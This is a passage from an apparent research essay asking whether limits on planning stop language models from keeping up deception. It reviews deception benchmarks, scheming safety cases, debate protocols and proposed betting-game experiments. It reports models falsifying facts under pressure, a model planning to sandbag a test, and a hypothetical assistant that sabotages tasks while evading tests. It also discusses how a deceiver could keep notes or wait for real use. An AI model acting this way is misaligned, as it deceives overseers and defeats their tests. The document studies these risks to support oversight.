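| GPT-4o | 64% | −0.75 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 76% | −0.18 |
| DeepSeek V3-0324 | 79% | −0.90 |

The rates measure how often the auditor found deception anywhere in a long project, not how long any one deception lasted. The supervisor seems to have noticed the deception in many cases, since its trust in DeepSeek V3-0324 fell almost to the bottom of the scale. Under the definition used here, a deception ends once the other party detects it, even if the model keeps repeating it.

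The auditor flagged gpt-oss-120b and DeepSeek V3-0324 almost equally often, but gpt-oss-120b lost much less of the supervisor's trust. Its misrepresentations may have been harder to notice during the project, or the auditor may have flagged more harmless statements by gpt-oss-120b. The average rates aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

### Did deception increase with pressure or time?

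Xu and colleagues tested the effect of pressure on two models by keeping the events the same and changing only their intensity. DeepSeek V3.1's rate of deception rose from 21% at low pressure to 36%, then 38%, then 48% at critical pressure. The difference between low and critical pressure is nearly three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

The evidence for GPT-4o is weaker. Its rate rose from 46% to 58% and 65%, then fell to 51% at critical pressure. Xu and colleagues noticed that under critical pressure, GPT-4o often wrote statements encouraging itself to be honest and reliable. This could explain the fall, in which case the model would have abandoned deception without having been caught. But the standard errors of these rates are between 7 and 15 percentage points, so the whole pattern could be due to chance.

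Models that needed more attempts to finish the project also had higher rates of deception, with a correlation of 0.72. Xu and colleagues suggest that less capable models struggle to satisfy the supervisor and then resort to deception. Deception may also cause the extra attempts, because the supervisor is instructed to reject work that contains serious deception. The correlation is between models, so it doesn't show that any one model became more deceptive as the project went on.

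The case studies give some evidence of how deception changes over time. Xu and colleagues describe a "chain of deception", in which a model first departs slightly from its instructions and then, if the supervisor doesn't correct it, invents information. In another case, the supervisor repeatedly told Gemini 2.5 Pro to cite its sources in a certain way. The model assured the supervisor that it understood the requirement but kept making the same mistake. Xu and colleagues interpret this as an intent to misrepresent its compliance, but it could also be an ordinary failure to follow instructions, combined with a habit of promising to do better.

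Some deception is visible only in context. For example, a model might leave out a problem several steps after the event that revealed it. Xu and colleagues compared four models and found that the auditor found more deception in all of them when it saw the full history than when it saw only the step after each event. The rates were higher by 7 percentage points on average and by 13 for GPT-4o. However, a longer record gives an auditor more chances to mistake an accidental inconsistency for a lie.

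### When a judge mistakes an error for a lie

The performer in *LH-Deception* may use only the company's internal files, and the auditor counts unlabelled outside information as falsification. A model that fills a gap with a plausible market figure from its training data would count as deceptive, even if the figure is correct. Falsification was the most common type of deception for most models, and this rule probably accounts for some of it. The supervisor's instructions contain the same rule, which partly explains why models with high rates of deception also lost the supervisor's trust.

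Xu and colleagues tried to exclude honest mistakes by requiring a plausible intent to mislead for advantage, but the events are designed so that deception always offers an advantage. The researchers count any deviation related to such a conflict as strategic falsification, not hallucination (an unintended false statement by a model). A model under pressure to produce a number may still get it wrong for the same reasons as a model under no pressure, and the auditor cannot see its chain of thought.

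The rates also depend heavily on the tasks. o4-mini's rate rose from 31% in the consulting project to 56% in a second project, planning a student hackathon, and GPT-4o's rose from 64% to 89%. One hackathon task requires a list of guest speakers marked as invited, confirmed or pending, although the performer can only write text and can't invite anyone. A model that marks a speaker as confirmed has made a false statement, but one that the task encourages.

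Human experts mostly agreed with the auditor, GPT-5. Three experts labelled 155 attempts from ten projects, and their agreement with GPT-5 had a Cohen's kappa of 0.73 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). In a separate review of one project, an expert disagreed with one of 16 judgments. The performer had proposed a threshold that wasn't in the source file, which the auditor called falsification and the expert considered a neutral suggestion. This agreement shows that people would apply the label in similar cases, but not whether the performer had the correct information when it wrote something false.

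Games make part of this easier because the experimenter knows each player's role and what the player has seen. If an impostor kills someone in the reactor room and immediately claims to have been elsewhere, the claim is false, and the model's own record of the game includes the killing. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso still needed a model judge, GPT-4o-mini, to score each output for lying and deception from 1 to 10. The judge rarely gave scores from 3 to 7, so the scores can separate deceptive from honest outputs but are a poor measure of how deceptive an output is.

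Impostors deceive often and crewmates almost never lie, so a method that only detects the role can appear to detect deception. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso trained linear probes on a model's activations, and the probes distinguished deceptive from honest outputs almost perfectly. But their deception labels correlated very closely with the impostor role, so the probes may have partly detected that the model had been told it was an impostor.

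*Telling FIBS* (2026) separates lying from role by labelling each independently. A Qwen3 model judges twice whether a statement is false given what the player knew, and the researchers keep only statements on which both judgments agree. Crewmates, who have the honest role, tell too few lies, so the researchers created 1,616 by instructing the same models to assert a specific falsehood in the crewmate's position. They can then test whether a detector responds to lies or to roles, although a lie told on instruction may differ internally from one that a model chooses to tell.

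The researchers also exclude statements that mislead without a false assertion. This makes the labels more reliable but removes the evasive statements that Milkowski and Weninger found to be the main form of deception in this game. If only false assertions count, a deception could therefore appear to end when the player has just become more evasive.

### When a deception ends

To measure how long a deception lasts, a researcher has to decide what counts as its end. It could end when the model contradicts an earlier claim, when another player sees through a consistent story, or when the model admits the truth. Only a contradiction is direct evidence that the model had trouble keeping its story consistent. A model may confess because a question prompted it to be honest, and a group voting at random may expel an impostor whose story was consistent.

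A deception can also outlast the experiment. If an Among Us game ends at step 50 and nobody suspects the impostor, the researcher doesn't know how much longer the deception could have lasted. Statisticians call such an observation censored. Counting it as a deception that ended at step 50 would underestimate the average duration, especially for the best deceivers, whose deceptions are the most likely to be intact when the game stops.

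## Would a planning limit prevent sustained deception?

The argument that a planning limit would prevent sustained deception has two premises. The first is that keeping up a false account requires tracking what the other party knows, anticipating questions and giving consistent answers. The second is that language models do these things unreliably. If both are true, a long enough deception will fail, even if the model tells each lie well.

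Research on people supports the first premise. *A Dynamic Epistemic Logic with Lying and Theory of Mind Limitations* cites experiments in which children who were better at lying also did better on stories that require theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs and intentions to others. According to *An Examination of the Motives for Attributing and Interpreting Deception*, a liar also has to watch the listener's reactions to see whether the lie is working.

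Evidence also supports the second premise. In Sobotka and colleagues' experiments, the models' beliefs about hidden facts became less coherent over long games. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) describes AI agents (models that carry out tasks over many steps) that take reasonable individual actions but fail because they never recheck earlier assumptions, such as which folder they are working in.

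The argument that a planning limit prevents sustained deception is strongest as a comparison between how long a model can keep up a deception and how long a harmful plan would require. It doesn't depend on models being unable to lie. If sabotaging a research project would take forty consistent answers and the model rarely manages ten, the project is fairly safe whether or not the model is honest.

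### The inability argument

A safety case is a structured argument that an AI system is unlikely to cause significant harm in a particular setting. Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024), in *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, sketch such arguments for scheming, which they define as covertly and strategically pursuing goals that the developers did not intend. They write the risk as a product:

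*P*(harm through scheming) = *P*(can scheme) × *P*(will scheme | can scheme) × *P*(harm | will scheme).

Developers can argue that the first factor is small, which Balesni and colleagues call a scheming inability argument. They can also argue that the third is small even without countermeasures, which is a harm inability argument.

A planning limit is better evidence that a model can't do serious harm by scheming (harm inability) than that it can't scheme at all (scheming inability). Balesni and colleagues define a model as capable of scheming if it can recognise that an overseer with opposing goals stands in its way and can respond strategically in at least some settings, for example by playing along. A model that plays along for five questions and then contradicts itself meets that definition, so its developers would have to show that five questions are too few for serious harm. Apollo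 Research's tests of o1, published a month later, also made scheming inability hard to claim for models as capable as o1, which kept up its deceptions in most of its answers to follow-up questions.

Any inability argument assumes that the tests resemble real use and elicit nearly the model's best performance. A model might underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Developers could rule this out by showing that the model can't scheme, but Balesni and colleagues note that this reasoning is circular when the test measures the abilities that sandbagging requires. A measured limit of twenty questions could therefore be real or feigned. Training the model on examples of the best possible answers should make feigning harder, but this check is less reliable in a long conversation because the model's own earlier answers move it away from those examples.

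In 2024, developers relied mainly on inability arguments, which Balesni and colleagues expected to become harder to make as systems improved. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) still lists templates for arguing inability in cybersecurity among existing approaches.

### The compounding model

The formula that Sinha and colleagues applied to the steps of a task also applies to the questions a deceiver must answer. If slips are independent and the first one ends the deception, a deceiver who has probability *p* of answering each question without a slip survives *n* questions with probability *p*<sup>*n*</sup>.

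| *p* per question | Survives 10 questions | Survives 100 questions | Even odds at about | 95% chance of survival up to about |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 60% | 0.6% | 14 questions | 1 question |
| 0.99 | 90% | 37% | 69 questions | 5 questions |
| 0.999 | 99% | 90% | 693 questions | 51 questions |

The last column supports the argument. A deceiver with a lot to lose from exposure would want much better than even odds of avoiding it, and in this model a deception with a 95% chance of surviving can last only about one-fourteenth as long as one with a 50% chance. But a small gain in reliability makes deceptions last much longer, as with the steps of a task.

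Data on AI agents offer a partial test of the formula. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Toby Ord proposed that agents fail at a constant rate for every minute a person would need for the task. If so, the time horizon for 80% success should be about a third as long as the horizon for 50% success. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), Kwa and colleagues at METR found that it was only a sixth to a quarter as long. Ord has since concluded that the failure rate probably falls as a task goes on. However, Zhao proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) that such data can't show this, because differences between tasks can produce the same curve.

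### Correlated slips

The same problem would affect a measurement of deception. Suppose that half of a model's cover stories are simple and survive each question with probability *p* = 0.999, while the other half are complicated, with *p* = 0.9. The average survival rate on the first question is about 0.95, so the compounding formula predicts that fewer than 1% of deceptions survive a hundred questions. The actual figure is 45%, and nearly all the survivors are simple stories. The failure rate appears to fall from 5% per question to 0.1%, although each story's own failure rate stays constant.

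Repeated attempts at the same task help show whether a model's failure rate changes during the task. If the rate within each task is constant, two attempts at a task should both succeed as often as one attempt at a task twice as long. Zhao found that double successes were more common than that for the five frontier models in an earlier version of METR's data. Under Zhao's assumptions, this rules out an average failure rate that is constant or falls as the task goes on. In a newer version, the result depended on how METR had obtained the human completion times. A rising failure rate could explain the earlier result, but human completion time may also be a poor measure of a task's difficulty.

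The risk of contradiction should rise with each answer in a deception, because each new answer has to agree with all the earlier ones. With *n* answers, there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs that could conflict. If each pair has a 0.1% chance of an obvious contradiction, the chance of at least one reaches 50% at about 38 questions, compared with 693 if each answer had a fixed 0.1% risk. This probably overstates the deceiver's risk, since many answers have nothing to do with each other and a model can reread the conversation.

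Failures may also come in clusters. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, treats the independence of errors as "a useful null model" that nobody has confirmed. In one benchmark it covers, capable models made a profit in most runs of a simulated vending-machine business, but every model had some runs in which it fell into a loop of errors and rarely recovered. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) reports that failures accelerate over long tasks. Its projections also show that mean reliability per step can be a poor guide to success over a whole task. With a mean of 61%, the compounding formula gives a 2% chance of completing eight steps, but the paper's projection is 42%, presumably because it averages over models or tasks with very different reliability.

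### What the questioner notices and asks

The formula assumes that every slip exposes the model. Suppose instead that a model slips on 5% of questions, the questioner notices one slip in five, and the model explains away half of those. Only 0.5% of questions then expose it, and the chance of exposure reaches 50% after about 138 questions instead of 14. Low detection rates are plausible, because *A Dynamic Epistemic Logic with Lying and Theory of Mind Limitations* reports that people are generally poor at detecting deception and cites truth-default theory, which holds that people assume others are telling the truth. A written record partly compensates for low detection, since anyone can search it later for contradictions that the questioner missed.

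A questioner can also concentrate on the hardest questions. Suppose that 95% of possible questions are routine, and the deceiver survives each with probability *p* = 0.999, while 5% are hard, with *p* = 0.5. If questions are chosen at random, the deceiver has a 50% chance of surviving about 26 of them. If the questioner asks only hard questions, it has a 50% chance of surviving one and a 6% chance of surviving four. If the questioner asks only routine questions, it has a 50% chance of surviving 693. The model is equally capable in all three cases, so a figure for how long it can deceive means little without a description of how the questions were chosen.

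### Deceptions that need little planning

Some deceptions prompt very few questions. A model that leaves a failed test out of a report has nothing to keep consistent unless someone asks about it. In Among Us, models deceived more often by being evasive than by lying. A deceiver may not even need to predict what the victim will do. *Deceptive behaviour in autism*, a research review, describes a study in which 14 autistic adolescents and adults tried to mislead an opponent about where an object was. Six succeeded, but only two of those six could say where the opponent would look. The sample is tiny, and other studies in the review found that people who understood false beliefs better also deceived better.

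These cases narrow the first premise without refuting it. An omission works until someone asks the right question, and a simple lie works when the victim has to believe only one false thing. For example, a single false invoice may be enough to steal a small sum. But misreporting a research project for months invites follow-up questions, requests for data and attempts to repeat the work.

A model can also deceive out of trained habit. Balesni and colleagues point out that someone could train a model to insert security flaws into code under certain conditions, even if the model could never have devised that plan itself. In that case, the person who trained the model did the planning. The researchers suggest addressing this possibility with separate evidence, such as evidence that security measures prevent tampering with the training data.

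Such a habit is likely to be rigid. The training may not have prepared the model to answer a reviewer who asks why the code is odd. Some of the models that Vaugrante, Carlon and colleagues trained to mislead users stopped doing so after one answer. But this rigidity does not help if the flaw causes damage before anyone asks.

### Notes, other agents and newer models

A model with access to files doesn't have to remember a false account. It can write down what it has told each person and check those notes before answering, much as software did part of the planning for models playing poker. But an overseer who finds the notes has proof of the deception.

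Notes and summaries can also lose details. *The Horizon Gap* describes agents that lost their safety instructions when software condensed a long history, because the summary kept only what seemed relevant to the current task. If a detail of a cover story hadn't come up for a hundred steps, a summary could drop it for the same reason.

Several agents could share a deception so that each has less to remember, but the questioner could then compare their accounts. If three agents each survive a question with probability *p* = 0.99, the group has even odds of lasting only 23 questions per agent. This figure counts the slips each agent makes alone, not disagreements between agents.

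Measured limits also go out of date. Kwa and colleagues found that the 50% time horizon had doubled about every 207 days. If the longest deception a model can sustain grew at that rate, which nobody has shown, a limit of 20 questions would rise to about 68 after one year and 230 after two. Developers would have to repeat the inability argument for every new model. Overseers can use newer models too, so longer deceptions are a greater danger only if overseers' ability to question models improves more slowly than models' ability to deceive.

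### Depth relative to the overseer

How deeply a deceiver has to reason depends on whom it is trying to fool. Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2024) studied this in a 12-round ultimatum game between simulated players, not language models (*Mitigating Deception in a Cognitive Hierarchy with Off-Policy Counterfactual Anomaly Detection*). In each round, a sender offers a receiver a share of one unit of money. If the receiver rejects the offer, neither player gets anything.

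A level-0 sender doesn't think about the receiver's reasoning. It either makes random offers or starts near zero and offers more after a rejection. A level-1 receiver tries to work out which kind of sender it faces. If rejections lead to better offers, it rejects low ones. If the offers are random, rejecting them achieves nothing, so it accepts them all. (Alon and colleagues start counting at −1, so their own level numbers are one lower.)

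A level-2 sender exploits this reasoning. It begins with a fairly generous offer, which a sender who starts near zero would be very unlikely to make, so the receiver concludes that the offers are random. The sender then cuts its offers sharply. The receiver's belief doesn't change, because a random sender is equally likely to make any particular series of offers. The deception lasted all 12 rounds, and the sender kept 40% to 70% more than the receiver expected.

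The sender needed only one more level of strategic depth than the receiver to do this, and a level-3 receiver could have anticipated the trick. This weakens the argument from planning limits, because people average about 1.5 steps of such reasoning across many games, while some reasoning models have averaged more than three. Limits on lookahead or consistency may offer more protection against deception by language models than limits on strategic depth.

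A shallower player can still defend itself. Alon and colleagues gave the receiver two checks that don't require it to understand the sender's plan. The first tests whether the series of offers looks like one a random sender would produce, partly by measuring how much it can be compressed, since repetitive offers compress more than random ones. The second tests whether the receiver's total earnings are plausible. A random sender would offer an average of 6 units in total over 12 rounds, and would offer less than 3 in fewer than 1% of games. If the checks rule out every kind of sender the receiver knows, the receiver rejects all further offers, which reduces both players' earnings.

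This threat forced the deceptive sender to vary its offers and give up more money, even though the receiver was still at level 1. But strict checks also flagged senders who really were random, and the receiver then lost money by refusing to cooperate. An overseer that knows how an honest system would behave could similarly limit a deception it doesn't understand, but it would have to accept some false alarms.

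Deeper reasoning about other players can make false alarms worse. In Alon, Schulz and colleagues' *A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences* (2023), buyers pretended to want items they didn't prefer, and suspicious sellers learned to reinterpret or ignore the buyers' behaviour. In *(Mal)adaptive Mentalizing in the Cognitive Hierarchy, and Its Link to Paranoia*, overly cautious agents came to believe that honest partners were tricking them, and did worse as a result. Alon concludes in *Theory of Mind in Partially Observed, Mixed-Motive Games* that reasoning more deeply about others makes a player better at spotting manipulation but also more likely to see intent in random or harmless behaviour.

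### Debate between bounded players

Debate is a proposal for helping a weaker judge evaluate a more capable model. Two models argue about whether an answer is correct and try to expose flaws in each other's claims, and a human decides who is right. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) explain in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* that the original 2018 protocol assumed debaters with unlimited computing power. In 2020, Barnes pointed out that the protocol could fail if both debaters had equal but limited computing power.

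*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen et al., 2025) describes a difficulty called the obfuscated argument, in which a dishonest debater divides a false claim into many smaller ones so that only one is false and neither debater can find it. In the paper's example, finding it would mean factoring a number too large to factor in practice. Both debaters know there is an error somewhere, but the honest one can't show the judge where.

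In this case, a limit helps the deceiver. The dishonest debater doesn't know where the error is, so it can't reveal the location under questioning and doesn't have to keep its answers consistent with a secret. The deception succeeds because the honest debater can't find the error either.

In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' solution, the second debater assigns probabilities to the smaller claims instead of deciding which are true. This works when small errors in the parts don't change the conclusion too easily. But the second debater's winning strategy may depend in complicated ways on what the first debater does, so the second debater may have to reason about its opponent.

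Li and colleagues remove that requirement. Suppose two debaters, Alice and Bob, agree to accept a statement if most papers in a field support it, and Alice claims that two-thirds do. If the statement is false, at most half of the papers support it, so she has misreported at least a sixth of them. Bob then has at least a one-in-four chance of finding a false entry by picking a random paper from those she listed as supporting the statement. If Alice had claimed only 50 papers out of 99, a single false entry could decide the result, and Bob might have just a 1-in-50 chance of finding it. He can then object that her argument is too sensitive to small errors, and she loses.

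Bob and Alice can then keep dividing the chosen claim until it is simple enough for the human to judge. After *d* rounds, the probability that Bob has reached a false claim is at least 1/*ρ*<sup>*d*</sup>, where *ρ* measures the argument's sensitivity and equals 4 in the example. After three rounds, this is 1/64, so repeating the debate 44 times gives about even odds or better of catching Alice. With 99 papers per round, checking every possible line would mean checking about 970,000 lines. The compounding model applies here without assuming that Alice's chances are independent, because Bob makes a new random choice each time.

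Honesty is a dominant strategy for both debaters. It is best whatever the other does, so neither needs strategic depth to choose it. But Alice can't use this protocol to defend a true statement if every way of dividing it is too sensitive. Bob's guaranteed chance also falls quickly as the number of rounds grows. With *ρ* = 4 and ten rounds, it is about one in a million per debate. Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can do fundamentally better without further assumptions about how the human judges.

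These results describe bounded rationality as a limit on computing power. AISI asks whether other descriptions would lead to different equilibria in debate. They might, because language models tend to repeat one choice when they should choose at random. If Bob always picks from the top of the list, Alice can put her false entries at the bottom, where he will never find them. An ordinary random-number generator would solve this problem, but it would not help when a human judge believes a plausible false claim at the final step, because the protocol treats that judgment as correct.

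## Which experiments would establish the limits and their link to deception?

Good play in a hidden-information game shows that a model can play well with that prompt, reasoning budget and set of tools. Bad play is much harder to interpret, because the model may have misunderstood the prompt, used up its reasoning budget, lacked a tool it would normally have, or had some reason not to win. A low score is evidence of a planning limit only once the experimenter has ruled out these explanations.

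The experimenter should try several prompts, budgets and sets of tools, and estimate ability from the best setting, because results can depend on the prompt. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, bluffed in Strategic Claim only when the prompt included a story. Since the best of many scores is partly luck, the experimenter should choose the setting on one set of games and measure performance on another.

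### Tests that a model recognises

Motivation is the hardest explanation to rule out. Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* that tests must allow for systems that recognise them and adapt. They reproduce Claude 3.7's reasoning in a biology test whose documentation said that a high score would prevent deployment. The model worked out the correct answers, then planned to submit enough wrong ones to stay below 50%, which would have looked like ignorance. It changed its mind after considering that the test might really be about ethics, and submitted the correct answers.

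A system can behave differently in tests without planning to. Kovařík and colleagues cite an experiment on digital organisms in which researchers wanted to avoid fast replication and checked for it during certain periods. The organisms evolved to replicate slowly during those periods and fast at all other times.

The researchers also give an example in which a company tests a coding assistant on 1,000 tasks and, if it finds no sabotage, uses it on 10,000 real ones. An assistant that sabotages a random 1% of tasks has less than a 1 in 20,000 chance of passing. If the assistant instead chooses its own rate, can't tell tests from real use, and gains nothing from honest work, its best choice is to sabotage about one task in 1,000, which gives it a 37% chance of passing. But if it expects to recognise some real tasks with certainty, it may do best to behave perfectly in every test and wait for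 those tasks, in which case more tests make no difference.

Playing more hands of poker wouldn't expose deliberate underperformance; it would only measure the deliberately lowered score more precisely. Kovařík and colleagues note that when a strategic system can tell tests from real use, tests can establish a lower bound on its capability but not an upper bound. Tests therefore can't establish a planning limit for such a system, because a planning limit is an upper bound.

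Experimenters can still look for signs of underperformance. They can tell the model in half the trials that a high score will lead to its wider use, and in the other half that it will lead to its withdrawal. If the scores differ, the lower one isn't the model's limit. They can also disguise the game. Sobotka and colleagues found the same patterns when they presented their matrix games as financial decisions and The Chameleon as a search for a corporate spy, although a model might recognise those as tests too.

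A score well below chance is another warning sign that a model may know the right answers and be avoiding them. On decisions with two options, random guessing gets 35 or fewer out of 100 right only about 0.2% of the time. But a shallow player can also score below chance on questions where shallow reasoning leads to the wrong move, so this check needs to exclude such questions.

### A proposed family of betting games

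The experiment proposed here combines parts of several studies, and the combination is untested. It needs games that no model has seen and that a computer can solve exactly. Li and Huang (2026) invented one such game, ROVER Trials, in *Abstraction Agent*. Each player secretly holds one of 125 vehicles, which differ in power, grip and preferred terrain. The players bet, a random terrain is revealed, they bet again, and the vehicle that travels farther wins. A vehicle gets a bonus of 10 on its preferred terrain, while power and grip together contribute at most 8.

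Li and Huang used a language model to group similar vehicles for a solver, not to play the game. Now that they have published the rules, future models may train on them. A program that generates new rules and stakes for each experiment would avoid this problem.

The generator could start from Kuhn poker, which Sobotka and colleagues have already extended to more players, cards and rounds. Suppose that two players receive different numbers from 1 to *N* and bet over *R* rounds. In each round, a player with a given number can face four kinds of decision: opening, acting after a check, answering a bet, and answering a bet after checking. Three sequences lead to the next round: two checks, a bet and a call, or a check followed by a bet and a call. The number of information sets is therefore

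4*N*(1 + 3 + … + 3<sup>*R*−1</sup>) = 2*N*(3<sup>*R*</sup> − 1).

This gives 12 for Kuhn poker and 3,200 for a game with 20 numbers and four rounds, which is small enough to solve exactly. Changing the stakes helps detect memorized answers. With an ante of three chips and a bet of two, the second player should bluff with the lowest of three cards one time in four, so a model that gives the usual answer of one in three would be wrong.

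To separate the kinds of limit, an experimenter would first test the model against opponents whose strategies are fixed and stated in the prompt. These opponents can't adapt, so every position has a definite value given the model's belief, and lookahead depth is well defined.

Suppose there are two rounds, each player antes one chip, and every bet is one chip. The model moves first and holds a 2. The opponent holds a 4 or a 5 with equal probability. It never bets and always calls, except that if it holds the 4 and the model bets in both rounds, it folds to the second bet 80% of the time. Before the betting, the opponent shows a red or blue marker. It shows red 60% of the time with the 4 and 20% of the time with the 5, so a red marker raises the probability of the 4 from 50% to 75%.

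| Model's plan | Result against the 4 | Result against the 5 | Average after red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check in both rounds | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Bet in one round only | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| Bet in both rounds | +1 | −3 | 0 |

After a red marker, the model should bet twice. If it considers only the first round, it will check instead, because a called bet would lose one more chip. After a blue marker, the model should check, because the probability of the 4 is one third and betting twice loses 1.67 chips on average.

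The generator can then vary one requirement at a time:

- **Rounds.** The opponent folds only after a bet in every round, and the number of rounds rises from one to four. In some games, it folds only to a different sequence, so that a habit of betting doesn't pass for planning.
- **Hidden states.** The opponent may hold one of 2, 5, 20 or 50 numbers, while the game stays at one round.
- **Levels of reasoning.** The prompt gives the rules of a level-0 player and describes the opponent as someone who best-responds to that player, or to someone who does, and so on. The game has one round and several bet sizes.

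The last of these must meet Zhang and Sarkar's condition that each level leads to a different action. To tell levels 0 to 4 apart, a decision needs at least five possible actions, and the generator must discard any game in which two levels lead to the same one. The generator should also describe every level in the same form, because Claude Sonnet 4.6's errors coincided with a change of wording in Zhang and Sarkar's prompts.

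The stakes need adjusting too. In the example with the red marker, betting throughout beats checking by 0.8 chips with one round and by 1.4 chips with four. A player who follows the logit rule with *λ* = 1 would therefore choose correctly 69% of the time in the short game and 80% in the long one, and would appear to plan better in longer games. Rescaling the payoffs to keep the difference in chips constant prevents this false result.

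Each game also has a matched version in which the model can see the opponent's number. The opponent still follows its stated rules, which ignore the model's number. If it could use that number too, the game would be trivial, because whoever had the lower number would fold to any bet. The model should bet twice when it sees the 4 and check when it sees the 5. If it does this reliably but fails when the number is hidden, it has trouble inferring the number or using an uncertain belief. If it fails in the visible version only when there are several rounds, the likely cause is limited lookahead.

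### Supplying the missing step

The experimenter can locate a failure more precisely by giving the model part of the solution. Sobotka and colleagues supplied beliefs, and Zhang and Sarkar supplied the opponent's level. In the two-round example, three additions to the prompt would be useful.

| Added information | What the model still has to do | What an improvement suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Correct belief: the opponent has the 4 with probability 75% | Look ahead, calculate and choose | It had trouble inferring the hidden number |
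| Correct plan: after a bet, bet again; after a check, check again | Infer the number, calculate and choose | It had trouble looking ahead |
| Correct values: betting now is worth 0 and checking is worth −1 | Choose the larger value | It had trouble with at least one step before the choice |

Supplying only the belief or only the plan may not help a model that can neither infer the number nor look ahead, so the experiment also needs a condition that supplies both. If the model still fails with both but succeeds when given the values, the remaining difficulty is calculation.

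The extra text may also improve play simply by drawing attention to the problem. To check, the experimenter can remove the marker and state that the probability of the 4 is 25%. Betting twice would then lose two chips on average, so a model that uses the stated belief should switch to checking. A model that keeps betting may be treating the prompt as a hint to bet.

If the model has the correct values and still chooses the worse action, it may have misread the prompt, be biased toward a particular option, or be reluctant to bluff. Reluctance can be tested by replacing the opponent with a machine that has the same probabilities and payoffs, since no action then misleads anyone. A model that chooses correctly with the machine but not with the opponent is probably unwilling to bluff rather than unable to work out the better action.

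Games against fixed opponents don't reveal some mistakes, such as bluffing at the wrong rate. To find these, the experimenter should present every information set many times without describing the opponent, estimate the model's full strategy, and calculate its exploitability. A game with six numbers and two rounds has 96 information sets, so sampling each one 50 times would take 4,800 decisions.

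### Curves for different reasoning budgets

Provost and colleagues' results show that testing a model at only one reasoning setting can greatly understate its ability. GPT-5.4 lost 575 ± 69 mbb/hand without reasoning and 178 ± 37 with extra-high reasoning. An experimenter who tested it only without reasoning would have placed it close to a program that always folds, which lost 646.

More than two reasoning budgets are needed to show whether further reasoning would help. The experimenter could allow 0, 500, 2,000, 8,000 and 32,000 tokens of reasoning and plot accuracy against the required number of rounds for each budget. A convenient definition of the limit is the largest number of rounds at which the model chooses the best action at least 90% of the time. The 90% threshold is arbitrary, so the experimenter should also report the full curves.

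If planning depth rises from one round at 500 tokens to three at 32,000 and shows no sign of levelling off, the experiment has measured how much reasoning each extra round requires, but hasn't found a limit that more reasoning can't overcome. If the depth stays at two rounds from 2,000 tokens upwards, the evidence for such a limit is much stronger. The experimenter should record how many tokens the model actually used, because a run that stops after 1,500 tokens doesn't test the larger budgets. Running the same games with a code tool would show whether the limit remains when the model can write its own solver.

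### How many hands are enough?

The uncertainty of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of hands, so halving a confidence interval takes four times as many hands. Li and colleagues ran at least 5,000 hands per player in their PokerSkill experiments, at about $0.30 per hand for GPT-5.5. Halving the interval for that model would take 20,000 hands instead of 5,000 and cost $6,000 instead of $1,500. This is also why removing luck with AIVAT saves so many hands.

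Before planning a comparison, an experimenter has to know whether each ± figure is one standard error or a 95% interval, which is about twice as wide. *PokerSkill* describes the figures in its main results as one standard error in the caption, but its appendix describes all intervals as 95% intervals. Provost and colleagues' results mix the two conventions. The ±86 for Claude Opus 4.6 is a 95% interval, since their detailed results give a standard error of 44, while the ±37 for GPT-5.4 is one standard error.

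Suppose that the question is whether GPT-5.5 plays better than Claude Opus 4.6 when both use the PokerSkill rules. Their results were −57 ± 21 and −80 ± 29, a difference of 23. If the ± figures are standard errors, the standard error of the difference is

√(21<sup>2</sup> + 29<sup>2</sup>) ≈ 36,

and the 95% interval runs from −47 to +93. For an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 23 at the usual 5% threshold, the standard error has to be no more than 23/2.8, or about 8.2. That is 4.4 times smaller, so each model would have to play about 19 times as many hands, or 95,000. At $0.30 per hand for GPT-5.5 and $0.07 for Claude, the comparison would cost about $35,000. If the ± figures are 95% intervals, about 25,000 hands each would be enough, at a cost of about $9,000.

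Testing whether the rules help GPT-5.5 takes far fewer hands because the difference is larger. By the same calculation, detecting an improvement of 75 mbb/hand would take about 7,400 hands with the rules and 7,400 without.

The small games need far fewer trials because the solver gives the exact value of each action, so the luck of the deal doesn't affect the score. Distinguishing 90% accuracy from 80% with the same reliability takes about 200 decisions per condition. Four game lengths, five reasoning budgets and five kinds of help (none, belief, plan, both, and values) make 100 conditions, which require 20,000 decisions. Even if each decision cost as much as a whole hand in PokerSkill, the total would be $1,400 to $6,000 per model.

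These decisions should come from many games, since a model that misunderstands one game may get every question about it wrong. For example, 200 decisions from ten games provide only as much information as about 69 independent decisions if answers within a game have a correlation of 0.1.

### Predicting how long a deception will last

To test the link with deception, researchers first measure each model's limits and then use them to predict how long the model will keep up a false account. They must record these predictions before the deception games begin. Otherwise, they could explain almost any result afterwards by choosing whichever limit fits.

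Existing games are only partly suitable for these experiments. In The Chameleon, each player gives one clue before the vote, so a deception has hardly any time to fail. Kelly describes separate poker and Werewolf tests on Game Arena. Comparing a model's results on the two would be an easy preliminary check, but Werewolf games end for many reasons other than a player's inconsistent story.

A role-play interview would measure more directly how long a deception lasts. The model could play a warehouse worker who has taken some stock. It receives a record of what the worker did that week and a false account to defend, and it earns points for as long as the questioner believes the account. The questioner may ask up to 100 questions, in a fixed mix of routine and difficult ones. The experimenter records which question ended the deception and whether the cause was a contradiction, an unexplained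 suspicion or a confession. If the questioner still believes the account after question 100, the deception is recorded as unfinished rather than as ending there.

The same model should also defend a true account of equal length against the same questions. If its true accounts break down as early as its false ones, it has a general problem with consistency, and deception adds no further difficulty. If the false accounts break down earlier, that would suggest the model has trouble keeping track of both the real events and what the questioner knows.

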